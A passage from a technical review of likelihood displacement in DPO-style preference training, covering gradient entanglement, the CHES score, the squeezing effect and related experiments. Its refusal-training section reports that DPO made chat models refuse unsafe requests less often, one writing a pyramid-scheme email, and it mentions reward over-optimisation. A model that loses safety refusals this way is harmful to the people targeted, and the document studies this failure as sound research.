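where $z_i$ is the logit of token *i*. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average of all the changes. Its own logit can rise and it can still lose, if likely tokens rise further.

### One pair with independent logits

When each response has its own score, as in the separate-parameter model of Fisch and colleagues, gradient descent on a single pair pushes the preferred response's probability close to 1. The same happens with single-token responses whose logits are separate parameters. The softmax normaliser cancels out of the margin, leaving $z_w - z_l$, so a gradient step raises the preferred token's logit by some amount *s*, lowers the rejected token's logit by the same amount and leaves the other logits unchanged.

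No other token's logit has risen by more than the preferred token's, so the preferred token must gain probability, regardless of the starting probabilities or step size.

With a single pair, then, the probability of the preferred response can fall only if the logits cannot move independently, as is the case in a language model. The network condenses the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector of the same length, and its logit is the inner product of that vector and the hidden vector. A change in the hidden vector therefore shifts every logit at once.

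### Three tokens and one hidden vector

The preferred and rejected tokens can both lose probability even in a two-dimensional example. Their output vectors are (2, 1) and (2, 0), respectively, and a third token that appears in no preference pair has the output vector (0, 3). The hidden vector starts at about (1.59, 0.69), which gives the three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Training changes only the hidden vector.

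The gap between the first two logits widens fastest when the hidden vector moves along the difference between their output vectors, (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1). Moving it one unit in that direction raises the preferred logit by 1, leaves the rejected logit unchanged and raises the third logit by 3.

| Distance moved | Preferred | Rejected | Third token | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.693 |
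| 0.14 | 60.4% | 26.4% | 13.2% | 0.686 |
| 0.26 | 60.0% | 23.0% | 17.0% | 0.680 |
| 1 | 41.4% | 7.6% | 51.0% | 0.644 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 89.5% | 0.598 |

The margin grows and the loss falls in every row. The preferred token's probability rises slightly at first, because the third token is too unlikely to affect the average much, and drops below its starting value only after a move of about 0.26. Many tiny steps would follow the same line, so the fall doesn't depend on taking one large step. IPO's finite target doesn't prevent the fall, because with β = 0.1 in the version of Tang and colleagues, IPO would stop only after a move of 10, when the preferred token's probability would be about one in 80 million.

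The preferred and rejected tokens' output vectors have the same first coordinate, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the second. The third token gains the most probability because its output vector points entirely in the direction of that difference.

### Gradient entanglement

The example is an instance of a general condition that Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to all the model's parameters, that is, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to raise each response fastest. A step on the loss moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities change by

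$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx c\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

where *c* is a positive number that depends on the learning rate and on the loss. Each response's change includes the inner product of the two gradients, so pushing on one response also moves the other. Three outcomes are possible:

- If the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths, the preferred response rises and the rejected one falls.
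- If it exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$ but not $\|g_l\|^2$, both fall.
- If it exceeds $\|g_l\|^2$ but not $\|g_w\|^2$, both rise.

The inner product of $g_w$ and $g_l$ cannot exceed both $\|g_w\|^2$ and $\|g_l\|^2$, because the margin's change is proportional to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. At the start of the three-token example, $\|g_w\|^2$ is 0.05 and the inner product is −0.05, so the preferred token's probability rises. After a move of one unit, $\|g_w\|^2$ is 1.93 and the inner product is 2.87, and the probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred tokens fall.

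The choice among DPO, IPO and SLiC affects only *c*, as long as increasing the margin still lowers the loss, so it doesn't change which outcome occurs at a given point in training. Yuan and colleagues also worry about the third outcome, since a rejected response that becomes more likely may be unsafe.

Dividing the condition by the lengths of the two gradients shows that the preferred response's probability falls when the cosine of the angle between them exceeds $\|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$. If the rejected response's gradient is four times as long, a cosine of just over 0.25 is enough. A response that the model already predicts well tends to have a short gradient, because there is little left to correct. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO should therefore make this drop more likely, even if the two responses are only moderately alike.

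Yuan and colleagues prove that the entanglement is harmless in simple cases. If the hidden vectors are frozen and each response is one token, the preferred response's probability rises and the rejected one's falls, as with independent logits. But when two responses differ early on and then continue with the same words, the shared ending can lower the preferred response's probability.

For example, suppose the preferred response is "good movie", the rejected one is "bad movie", and the model gives "movie" a probability of 90% after "good" but only 50% after "bad". Training pushes "movie" up in the first context and down in the second, but the upward push is weaker because the probability there is already high. If the hidden vectors for the two contexts are nearly the same, both pushes act on nearly the same logit, and "movie" becomes less likely after "good" too. The word "good" still becomes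 more likely, but in a pair with one differing word and a hundred shared ones, small losses on the shared words can add up to more than that gain.

### Razin's theorems for a single token

The entanglement condition holds for any network, but it doesn't identify which texts have overlapping gradients. Razin and colleagues calculated the gradients for a simplified network in which the output vectors and hidden vectors are all free parameters. They analysed training under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size approaches zero.

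Theorem 1 covers training on one pair of single-token responses. In its formal version, the log-probability of the preferred token changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y_w) = k\Big[\,m - \big(1-\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)\big)\langle W_w, W_l\rangle - \sum_{z\neq y_w,y_l}\pi(z)\,\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l\rangle\Big].$$

Here *k* is a positive factor from the loss, *W* denotes a token's output vector, and the sum runs over all tokens outside the pair. The three terms in the brackets have separate roles:

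- *m* (not to be confused with the margin) is never negative and pushes the preferred token up. It grows with the squared lengths of the pair's output vectors and of the hidden vector.
- The next term pushes the preferred token down if its output vector resembles that of the rejected token.
- The sum pushes it down if likely tokens have output vectors that point along the difference $W_w - W_l$.

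In the three-token example, with the output vectors frozen, the upward term starts at 3.2 and the two downward terms at 2.8 and 0.3, so the preferred token gains probability slowly. After a move of one unit, the upward term is still about 3.2, but the third token has become likely and its term has grown to 1.5. The net rate is now about −0.9, so the preferred token loses probability.

The theorem also shows that the example depends heavily on keeping the output vectors fixed. If they were trained too, the hidden vector's length would add 2.1 to the upward term at the start, and the preferred token's probability would rise quickly. Whether displacement occurs in this model therefore depends on how similar the output vectors are and how long they are relative to the hidden vector.

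Theorem 2 identifies which tokens gain probability. The log-probability of any token *z* outside the pair changes at a rate proportional to $\langle W_z, W_w - W_l\rangle$, plus a term shared by all such tokens. So the tokens whose $W_z$ aligns best with $W_w - W_l$ grow fastest in relative terms.

Razin and colleagues use this result to explain how probability can move to tokens that mean the opposite of the preferred one. Output vectors tend to encode meaning as directions, so two tokens with similar meanings share most of their vector, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part. In the three-token example, 80% of the squared length of the difference is perpendicular to the preferred token's vector. A preference for "No" over "Never" would likewise cancel much of their shared negative meaning, and the remainder could point in almost any direction, including towards "Yes".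 The theorem allows this outcome, but predicting it for a particular pair of words requires the model's actual vectors.

Other pairs in the dataset can add to the fall. This can happen when judges prefer a token for one prompt and reject it for another, but also, less obviously, when the second pair doesn't contain the first prompt's preferred token at all. If the two prompts' hidden vectors have a positive inner product, training on the second pair also raises the logit of its own preferred token on the first prompt. If that token was already more likely there than its rejected partner, the softmax total grows and the first prompt's preferred token loses probability. Razin and colleagues found positive inner products between prompts in all three models they checked on one set of prompts, so this spillover should be common.

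### Longer responses and the CHES score

Theorem 3 extends the analysis to responses of several tokens. The effects of Theorem 1 remain at the first position where the responses differ. The theorem also adds two sets of inner products between hidden vectors. The first set pairs every position in the preferred response with every position in the rejected response, and the second pairs the preferred response with itself.

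Each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which measures how closely the corrections to the model's predictions at the two positions agree. In the "movie" example, if the model were choosing between only two words, the coefficient would be 0.10 for the two occurrences of "movie" paired with each other and 0.02 for the preferred occurrence paired with itself. If the hidden vectors are equal, the net effect on "movie" after "good" is 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08, so its probability falls.

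Computing every coefficient is cumbersome, and Razin and colleagues found that most were positive across several models and datasets. They therefore set them all to one, which reduces the theorem's new terms to a single number per pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2, \qquad H_w=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}, \quad H_l=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k}}.$$

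The vector $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the model's hidden vector after it has read the prompt and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the preferred response, just before it predicts the *k*-th. $H_w$ is the sum of these vectors over the whole response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The first term of the score measures how much the two sums point in the same direction. The second subtracts the similarity of $H_w$ to itself, which represents how much the preferred response's own training signal raises its likelihood.

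If $H_w$ is (3, 1), a rejected response with the same sum scores 0. A rejected response with a sum of (−1, 3), at a right angle to $H_w$, scores −10, and one with a sum of (6, 2), in the same direction as $H_w$ but twice as long, scores +10. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. Developers can compute the score before training, with one pass of the model over the data.

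The score depends heavily on length. Inner products between hidden vectors are nearly always positive in current models (over 99% of them for Llama-3-8B on the preference dataset UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. To filter data, Razin and colleagues use a normalised version that divides the first term by the product of the two responses' lengths in tokens and the second by the square of the preferred response's length. If the sum of (6, 2) came from a response with twice as many tokens, the normalised score would be 0.

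CHES estimates how far the preferred response's probability will fall, but not which responses will gain probability instead. The theory has a formula for how any other response's probability changes, but the signs of its coefficients vary, and Razin and colleagues say it is difficult to characterise in general which responses gain. Theorem 2 gives a clear answer, but only for single tokens.

### The squeezing effect

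Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different explanation, based on what happens when training lowers a response's probability. They divide the effect of a training step into three factors. The first is the residual, the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the target, which determines the direction and strength of the update. The second measures how strongly training on one text affects predictions on another. The third accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. They assume that the relative influence of one text on others stays fairly stable during training.

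DPO has one residual that pulls the preferred response up and another that pushes the rejected one down. The squeezing effect concerns only the downward push. At a single position with a frozen hidden vector, where only the output vectors train, pushing down the rejected token with strength *s* lowers its logit by *s*(1 − π(y_l)) and raises the logit of every other token *i* by *s*π(*i*). The tokens that were already likely therefore get the largest boost. Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains.

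What happens to the remaining tokens depends on the shape of the distribution. For a small push, the rule at the start of this section implies that another token gains only if its probability exceeds

$$\sum_j \pi(j)^2 - \pi(y_l).$$

If all tokens are equally likely, this threshold is zero and every other token gains equally. If one token dominates, the sum of squared probabilities is large, and the dominant token may be the only one whose probability exceeds the threshold. A smaller π(y_l) raises the threshold, so the effect is worst when the rejected token was already unlikely.

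In this example, four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%. Judges prefer the second and reject the last. The threshold is about 53%. The table shows the effect of a downward push on the rejected token with *s* = 1, both alone and combined with an equal upward push on the preferred token.

| Token | Start | Downward push only | Both pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 70% | 80.3% | 52.3% |
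| Preferred | 20% | 13.9% | 40.7% |
| Other | 9% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

With the downward push alone, the most likely token gains ten percentage points, although the rejected token had only one to lose. The rest comes from the preferred token and the remaining token. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why almost every response they tracked lost probability under DPO, and why models sometimes end up repeating simple phrases. They expect the effect to be most serious with pairs written by people or by other models, because the model being trained is then likely to assign both responses a low probability.

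The push on the rejected token doesn't weaken as the token becomes less likely, because 1 − π(y_l) stays close to 1. Only the weight σ(−*m*) in the DPO gradient, where *m* is the margin, reduces it. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, this reduction is often too small for "easy negatives", rejected responses on which the loss is already small. The paper attributes squeezing to this unregulated gradient rather than to preference optimisation itself.

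The last column of the table is a problem for the account. When both pushes act at the same position, the boosts of *s*π(*i*) cancel exactly. This leaves the independent-logit case from earlier, and the preferred token's probability doubles. Razin and colleagues prove that with one pair, single-token responses and a frozen hidden vector, the preferred token never becomes less likely during training. The squeezing effect therefore cannot cause displacement in the setting where Ren and Sutherland derived it.

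Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when they act in identical contexts, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. In responses of several tokens, the contexts differ after the first token on which the responses disagree. The downward push after "bad" squeezes probability towards the tokens that were already most likely there, but this can affect the preferred response only if the hidden vectors after "good" and "bad" are related. The account therefore requires contexts that are similar enough for the squeeze to spread but different enough that the upward push doesn't cancel it. Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

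Later papers have built on this idea. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning method that samples new responses throughout training, and defines a score meant to find harmful tokens before an update. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to residuals that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. It also treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as synonyms, although squeezing is one proposed cause of displacement, which is the observed fall in probability.

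### The 3D-properties account

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe DPO's failure as a sequence of three events. The rejected response's likelihood drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing rejected responses, and probability disperses to unseen ones. They derive the sequence by differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities themselves. The ratio of the two derivatives is

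$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi(y_l)} \Big/ \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi(y_w)} = -\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}.$$

If the preferred response has a probability of 50% and the rejected one 0.1%, the loss is 500 times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability. When β is below 1 and the rejected response's probability, π(y_l), approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to π(y_l) goes to infinity, while the derivative with respect to the preferred response's probability goes to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that training can no longer steer the preferred response.

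The derivatives are correct, but the conclusion depends on measuring sensitivity per unit of absolute probability. Training changes parameters, which affect probabilities through logits, and a given change in a logit barely alters a probability that is already tiny. The derivatives with respect to log-probability are equal and opposite, −βσ(−*m*) and +βσ(−*m*), at every stage of training, and both shrink as the margin grows. The infinite derivative is therefore not evidence that the downward push comes to outweigh the upward one.

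Yan and colleagues attribute the fall in the preferred response's probability to the many tokens and patterns it often shares with the rejected response. Their argument depends mainly on this overlap, which the entanglement condition makes precise. They also write that the lost probability will "randomly disperse" into unseen responses. The dispersal follows from the fact that probabilities sum to one, but its randomness is an extra assumption.

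Yan and colleagues reproduced this sequence in a toy model, a small neural network that assigned probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Four responses were preferred, four were rejected, and two appeared in no pair. When each of the eight trained responses started at 12%, the preferred ones rose early in training and fell later, while the two unseen ones rose. Only these two were outside the data, so the lost probability had to go to them, and the experiment cannot distinguish random dispersal from a more selective kind. Yan and colleagues also tried a starting probability of 2%, to represent responses that the model would seldom write itself. The problems were mildest when both preferred and rejected responses started at 12%. In that case, the best response peaked at about 60% and little probability reached the unseen ones. They attribute this to rejected responses taking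 longer to vanish when they start out likely.

### Which responses should gain

The accounts overlap on why the preferred response falls and diverge on what replaces it.

| Account | Main simplification | Responses that should gain |
|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | Hidden vectors are free parameters; infinitely small steps | Those aligned with the difference between the pair |
| Ren and Sutherland | Frozen hidden vectors; downward push only | The one the model already favours most |
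| Yan and colleagues | Derivatives of probabilities, not parameters | Unseen responses at random |
| Yuan and colleagues | First-order approximation of one step | No prediction |

In the three-token example, the token that gains probability depends on which parameters are trained. If the hidden vector moves, probability goes to the third token, which starts at only 10% but aligns best with the difference. With a frozen hidden vector, the squeezing rule applies and probability goes to the most likely token other than the rejected one, which is the preferred token. A real model trains both kinds of parameter, and its hidden vectors can't move independently, because they all come from the same network and a change that helps at one position affects many others. Neither simplification is obviously closer to practice. The bag-of-words result of Fisch and colleagues, in which probability goes to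 a response repeating the word that most distinguishes the preferred one, fits the alignment view.

Theorem 2 concerns log-probabilities, so an aligned token that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand has made a large gain by the theorem's measure, but it will still rarely appear in the output. For the same change in log-probability, a token that starts at 20% gains far more probability. A list of the tokens that gain the most probability will therefore include many that the model already favoured, even if alignment alone determines the relative changes. Unlikely tokens that align with the difference provide a better test of the two predictions. Theorem 2 implies that their log-probabilities should rise more than those of other tokens, whereas squeezing implies that they should fall along with nearly all the others.

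The effect of fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses before DPO is less useful for deciding between the explanations. Ren and Sutherland expect it to make the fall larger because it concentrates the model's probability on fewer outputs. The entanglement condition also suggests a larger fall, because fine-tuning shortens the preferred gradient. So does the forward-KL defence, according to which the fall is harmless.

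Pairs generated by the model itself separate the theories better. The squeezing account predicts a smaller fall in probability for these pairs, because the model was already fairly likely to write the rejected response. Under the similarity account, the fall could be larger, because two answers by the same model to the same prompt may be similar and so have a high CHES score.

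## Small experiments on where the probability goes

The theories disagree about which responses gain probability when the preferred one loses it. Researchers can't check this directly for ordinary text because there are too many possible responses to list. They have instead used tasks with so few possible answers that they can measure the probability of each one, and safety training, where an answer either refuses a request or complies with it.

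### A tree with 27 paths

In their 2024 scaling-laws paper, Rafailov and colleagues built a miniature version of text generation. The model makes three choices in a row, each among three options, so there are 27 possible paths. Each choice stands for a token and each path for a complete response. The model is a small recurrent network, which uses the same weights at every step, so training on one path also affects the others.

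With the options numbered 0, 1 and 2, the network first learned to imitate the paths 0-0-0, 1-1-0 and 2-2-2. It then trained on a single preference, for 1-1-0 over 0-0-0, using DPO, IPO or SLiC with β at 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used only one preference to exaggerate the shortage of data in real preference training.

All three methods moved a large share of the probability to paths outside the pair, with similar trends for every β. The preferred path often lost much of its own probability. Most of the gains went to a few unseen paths, which fits poorly with Yan and colleagues' assumption that probability disperses randomly. DPO's results were noisy. In one run the preferred path kept much of its probability, and three repetitions with the same β again gave erratic curves. Rafailov and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss has many solutions.

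The tree experiment supports the first two links of the causal claim, at least for a tiny network with almost no data. It can't test the third, because none of the other 25 paths is better or worse than the preferred one.

### One prompt and one-word answers

Razin and colleagues used real words, so they could compare the preferred answer's meaning with that of whatever replaced it. Their prompts came from Persona, a dataset that presents a statement and asks whether the model would say it. They took 1,000 prompts about whether the ends justify the means and three open models from 2024, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned the models once to answer with a single token such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Never". Each DPO run then made 100 updates on one randomly chosen prompt with one pair of tokens.

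Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, interference between training examples or the fine-tuning stage. Using one prompt and one-token answers rules out long responses and interference between preference pairs as causes. The preferred token's probability still dropped by 21 to 96 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the pair.

However, these figures measure the change from a high point during training to a later low point, not from the start of training to the end. The appendix lists the three tokens that had gained the most probability since the start, and the pattern there is different.

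| Model | Preferred over rejected | High point and later low | Runs with the preferred token among the top three gainers after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | 8 of 8 (average gain 18 points) |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | 1 of 8 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | 10 of 10 (71 points) |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | 10 of 10 (84 points) |
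| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | 0 of 10 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | 5 of 5 (86 points) |

In four of the six cases, the preferred token was more likely after 100 updates than before DPO began. The formal definition of displacement compares the model before and after training, so these four cases would not count as displacement at that point.

In the other two cases, the probability went to different spellings of the same word. Language models have separate tokens for "No", "no" and the same words with a space in front. In OLMo-1B, the two versions with a leading space together gained 84 points. In Llama-3-8B, two lower-case versions of "Yes" gained 95. This displacement is benign because a reader would see practically the same answer.

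The paper drew attention because training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by an average of 40 points within five updates. "Yes" was among the top three gainers in all eight stable runs. This is catastrophic displacement, because "Yes" means the opposite of the preferred answer. After 25 updates, "Yes" had dropped out of the top three and " no" had gained 90 points. The other two models showed the effect only occasionally. In Gemma-2B, "Yeah" gained 13 points in one run out of ten. In Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the tokens "No" and "Never" each appeared among the top gainers in one run out of five.

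Here more training repaired the damage, whereas over-optimisation normally gets worse with training. But all 100 updates used the same prompt. In a real run, a model usually sees each pair once or a few times, so the first five updates may be more representative.

Without the fine-tuning stage, the preferred token's probability still fell by 10 to 99 percentage points from its peak, so the forward-KL defence, which relies on that stage, cannot explain every fall. With IPO in place of DPO, the falls ranged from 1 to 87 points. OLMo-1B's probability for "No" again dropped to 1%, and its probability for "Yes" had risen by 50 points after 25 updates. As the theory predicts, IPO's finite target didn't prevent the fall.

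Razin and colleagues also checked the geometry behind their explanation. In all six cases, more than half of the squared length of the difference between the two tokens' output vectors was perpendicular to the preferred token's vector. But the share didn't track how bad the outcome was. It was highest, at over 99%, for Gemma-2B with "No" over "Never", which had the smallest fall of the six, and about 66% for OLMo-1B with the same two words, where the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

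### Which pairs cause the fall

Razin and colleagues tested whether the CHES similarity score predicts how far the log-probability of a preferred response will fall. They scored 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, and most of the 9,691 human-judged pairs in AlpacaFarm. After ranking the pairs by score, they took subsets of 512 from the bottom, the top and three points in between. They then trained a fresh copy of each model on each subset and recorded the average change in the log-probability of that subset's preferred responses.

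On UltraFeedback, the higher a subset's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, and this held for every model. The fall was large in the highest-scoring subset, while in the lowest-scoring subset the probability rose somewhat. The results on AlpacaFarm and with IPO were similar.

Two simpler measures of similarity failed the same test. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden vectors. When Razin and colleagues used either measure to form the subsets, the preferred responses became *more* likely in almost all of them and only slightly less likely in the rest. Displacement is therefore not inevitable with DPO, even on standard datasets. However, each run was short, with 16 updates at a low learning rate.

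Length may explain part of the score's success, because this test used CHES without length normalisation. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B had a preferred response of 210 tokens and a rejected one of 425. One of the lowest-scoring pairs had a 508-token recipe for crab bisque as the preferred response and a 16-token rejected response with a title and a confidence rating but no recipe. The test did not include difference in length among the rival measures, so token counts might have ranked the subsets just as well.

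The subset tests bear only on the first link, because they tracked the preferred responses and not the ones that replaced them.

### Dialogue data and the most likely output

Newer measurements cover more of the distribution. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model from 2023, on Anthropic's dialogue pairs for several epochs. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 11.90 on average, making them about 150,000 times less likely, and that of the rejected responses fell by 26.35. The log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85.

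Responses unrelated to the pair lost 27.55, slightly more than the rejected responses did. The second link of the causal claim therefore needs a qualification, because probability moves to only some unseen responses, while many others lose at least as much as the response that training is meant to suppress. This pattern fits the squeezing effect, in which probability collects on outputs that the model already favoured. It doesn't settle the third link, because a gain in the most likely output could mean more reliable answers or repetitive ones.

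The same experiments show in practice how little the loss determines. Mouiche and Bahi compared DPO with IPO and with their own variant, Gate-DPO, which reduces the downward push on a rejected response once its tokens become very unlikely. The table shows changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M.

| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
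| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO (sequence-level gate) | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO and Gate-DPO widened the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses by exactly the same amount. But the log-probability of unrelated responses fell more than five times as much under IPO, and the log-probability of preferred responses rose under one method and fell under the other.

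The size of the fall varied greatly between models. On the same dialogue data, the preferred responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback they rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. Mouiche and Bahi conclude that model size alone doesn't determine how much squeezing occurs. But LLaMA-7B would show little displacement in any case, because it hardly learned the preferences. Its rejected responses fell by just 0.88 on the dialogue data, so the gap between preferred and rejected responses widened by 0.82, compared with 14.45 for Pythia-410M.

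The paper compares output quality on 30 held-out prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged answers from Pythia-410M and LLaMA-7B, and they preferred the gated versions of four methods to the ungated ones in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons. Thirty prompts are too few to tell 52% from a tie. The gated versions also won with LLaMA-7B, but ordinary DPO had made the preferred responses more likely for that model on that dataset, so the advantage there can't come from preventing a fall in their likelihood.

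### Refusal training

The refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues is the only one here that covers all four links in the claim. They tried to make two chat models from 2024, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. They used 435 of the 450 unsafe prompts in the SORRY-Bench test set. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model classified each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal always beat a non-refusal. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model picked the winner.

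Both models already refused most of the requests, so over 70% of the pairs were two refusals. One prompt asks for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two answers both decline in one sentence and then offer other help, in slightly different words, but after DPO the model wrote the email.

On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. This is over-optimisation, because the loss improved while refusals, which the training was supposed to strengthen, became much less common. Refusal rates don't show whether the models also got worse at ordering held-out pairs, so we can't tell from them whether the models over-fitted in the strict sense.

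Razin and colleagues then tried two other datasets. The first was a "gold" set, in which each pair combined a refusal and a non-refusal that other models had written and people had labelled. The second was the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tend to score high, so this filter is more likely to keep pairs with one of each.

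| Training data | Preferred log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Preferred log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| Filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose |

The results for the gold pairs fit the causal claim, since the preferred refusals became more likely and the models kept refusing. The results for the filtered pairs don't fit it, because the preferred refusals still lost a great deal of probability but the models refused more often. Other refusals must have gained more probability than the preferred ones lost, so this displacement was benign. A fall in the likelihood of the preferred response is therefore not enough to cause harm, even in the setting where the harm was first demonstrated.

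The similarity account explains the difference. When both responses are refusals, they differ in wording, so training on that difference does not reinforce refusing. When the preferred response refuses and the other complies, training favours refusal itself, which can make other refusals more likely too.

Other differences between the runs make the comparison harder to interpret. The filtered set contained about 18 pairs, against roughly 370 in the original, so the model had far less training. Results were similar with up to 15% of the pairs, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were used. No run used a random 5% of the pairs, which would have separated the benefit of choosing the right pairs from the benefit of using so few. The gold runs used a fifth of the original runs' learning rate. For the original pairs, Razin and colleagues had picked the highest rate that still reduced the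 loss, 50 times the rate in their subset tests, so the large drops reflect fairly aggressive training.

One further result is hard to explain by displacement alone. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two non-refusals, the preferred responses lost probability and refusal rates dropped as they had on the full data. The preferred responses in these pairs comply with the unsafe request, so the probability they lost could easily have gone to refusals. The drop suggests that the training also weakened refusal more generally. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning on apparently harmless data made models less safe. Such damage would fit the view that moving away from the reference model causes the harm, but they did not measure distance from that model.

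They don't claim that displacement is usually catastrophic. Because direct preference learning has often improved instruction following and benchmark scores, they infer that displacement "may often be benign in such settings" and need no remedy. This is plausible, because most requests have many acceptable answers, and a paraphrase of a good answer is usually good too. But better scores show only that the benefits of training outweighed any harm, so some displacement could still have been harmful.

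### Pairs that differ only in style

Pairs that agree in substance also occur outside safety training. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) found many such pairs when they used DPO to help a model recall facts from documents it had already trained on. The preferred response to each question was a reference answer, and the rejected one was the model's own. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer agreed with the reference on the facts and differed only in style, such as length and wording. Standard DPO on these pairs didn't improve accuracy. Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that it suppressed correct knowledge along with the style of the model's answers.

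The remedy reverses the preference in the style-only pairs, so that the model's own correct answer is preferred. It also weights those pairs so that the pull towards the reference answers' style cancels out across the dataset. If two pairs differ in facts and three only in style, each style-only pair gets a weight of 2/3. With the same reference answers, this version did improve accuracy.

The reversal had a side effect that was visible in the model's output. In most pairs, training now lowered the likelihood of the reference answer, including the token that marks the end of a response. All the reference answers end with that token, so the model became less likely to stop, and it repeated itself endlessly until Yamamoto and Kawahara left the token out of the likelihood calculation. The end token matters more than the exact wording of a long answer because every answer needs it and it normally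 has much of the probability at the point where an answer should stop. Here the reversed pairs lowered its probability directly, but ordinary DPO could have a similar effect if the preferred responses' end tokens lost probability along with the rest of the text. That might contribute to the growing answer lengths that Zhao and colleagues and Guo and colleagues observed.

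## Training sweeps: likelihood, divergence and output quality

Small experiments can follow individual responses, but they don't show how the quality of ordinary text changes as training continues. To measure this, researchers train many copies of a model with different settings, save each copy at several points, and plot its output quality against its distance from the reference model. These sweeps test the last step of the causal claim, that output quality declines, and show roughly when the decline begins.

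### A fixed reward model in place of people

DPO researchers went looking for a pattern known from RLHF. Human judgements cost too much to collect at every checkpoint, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept 10% of the pairs for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised language models, mostly one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

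They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, so the model itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model so that it writes high-scoring answers. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

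$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

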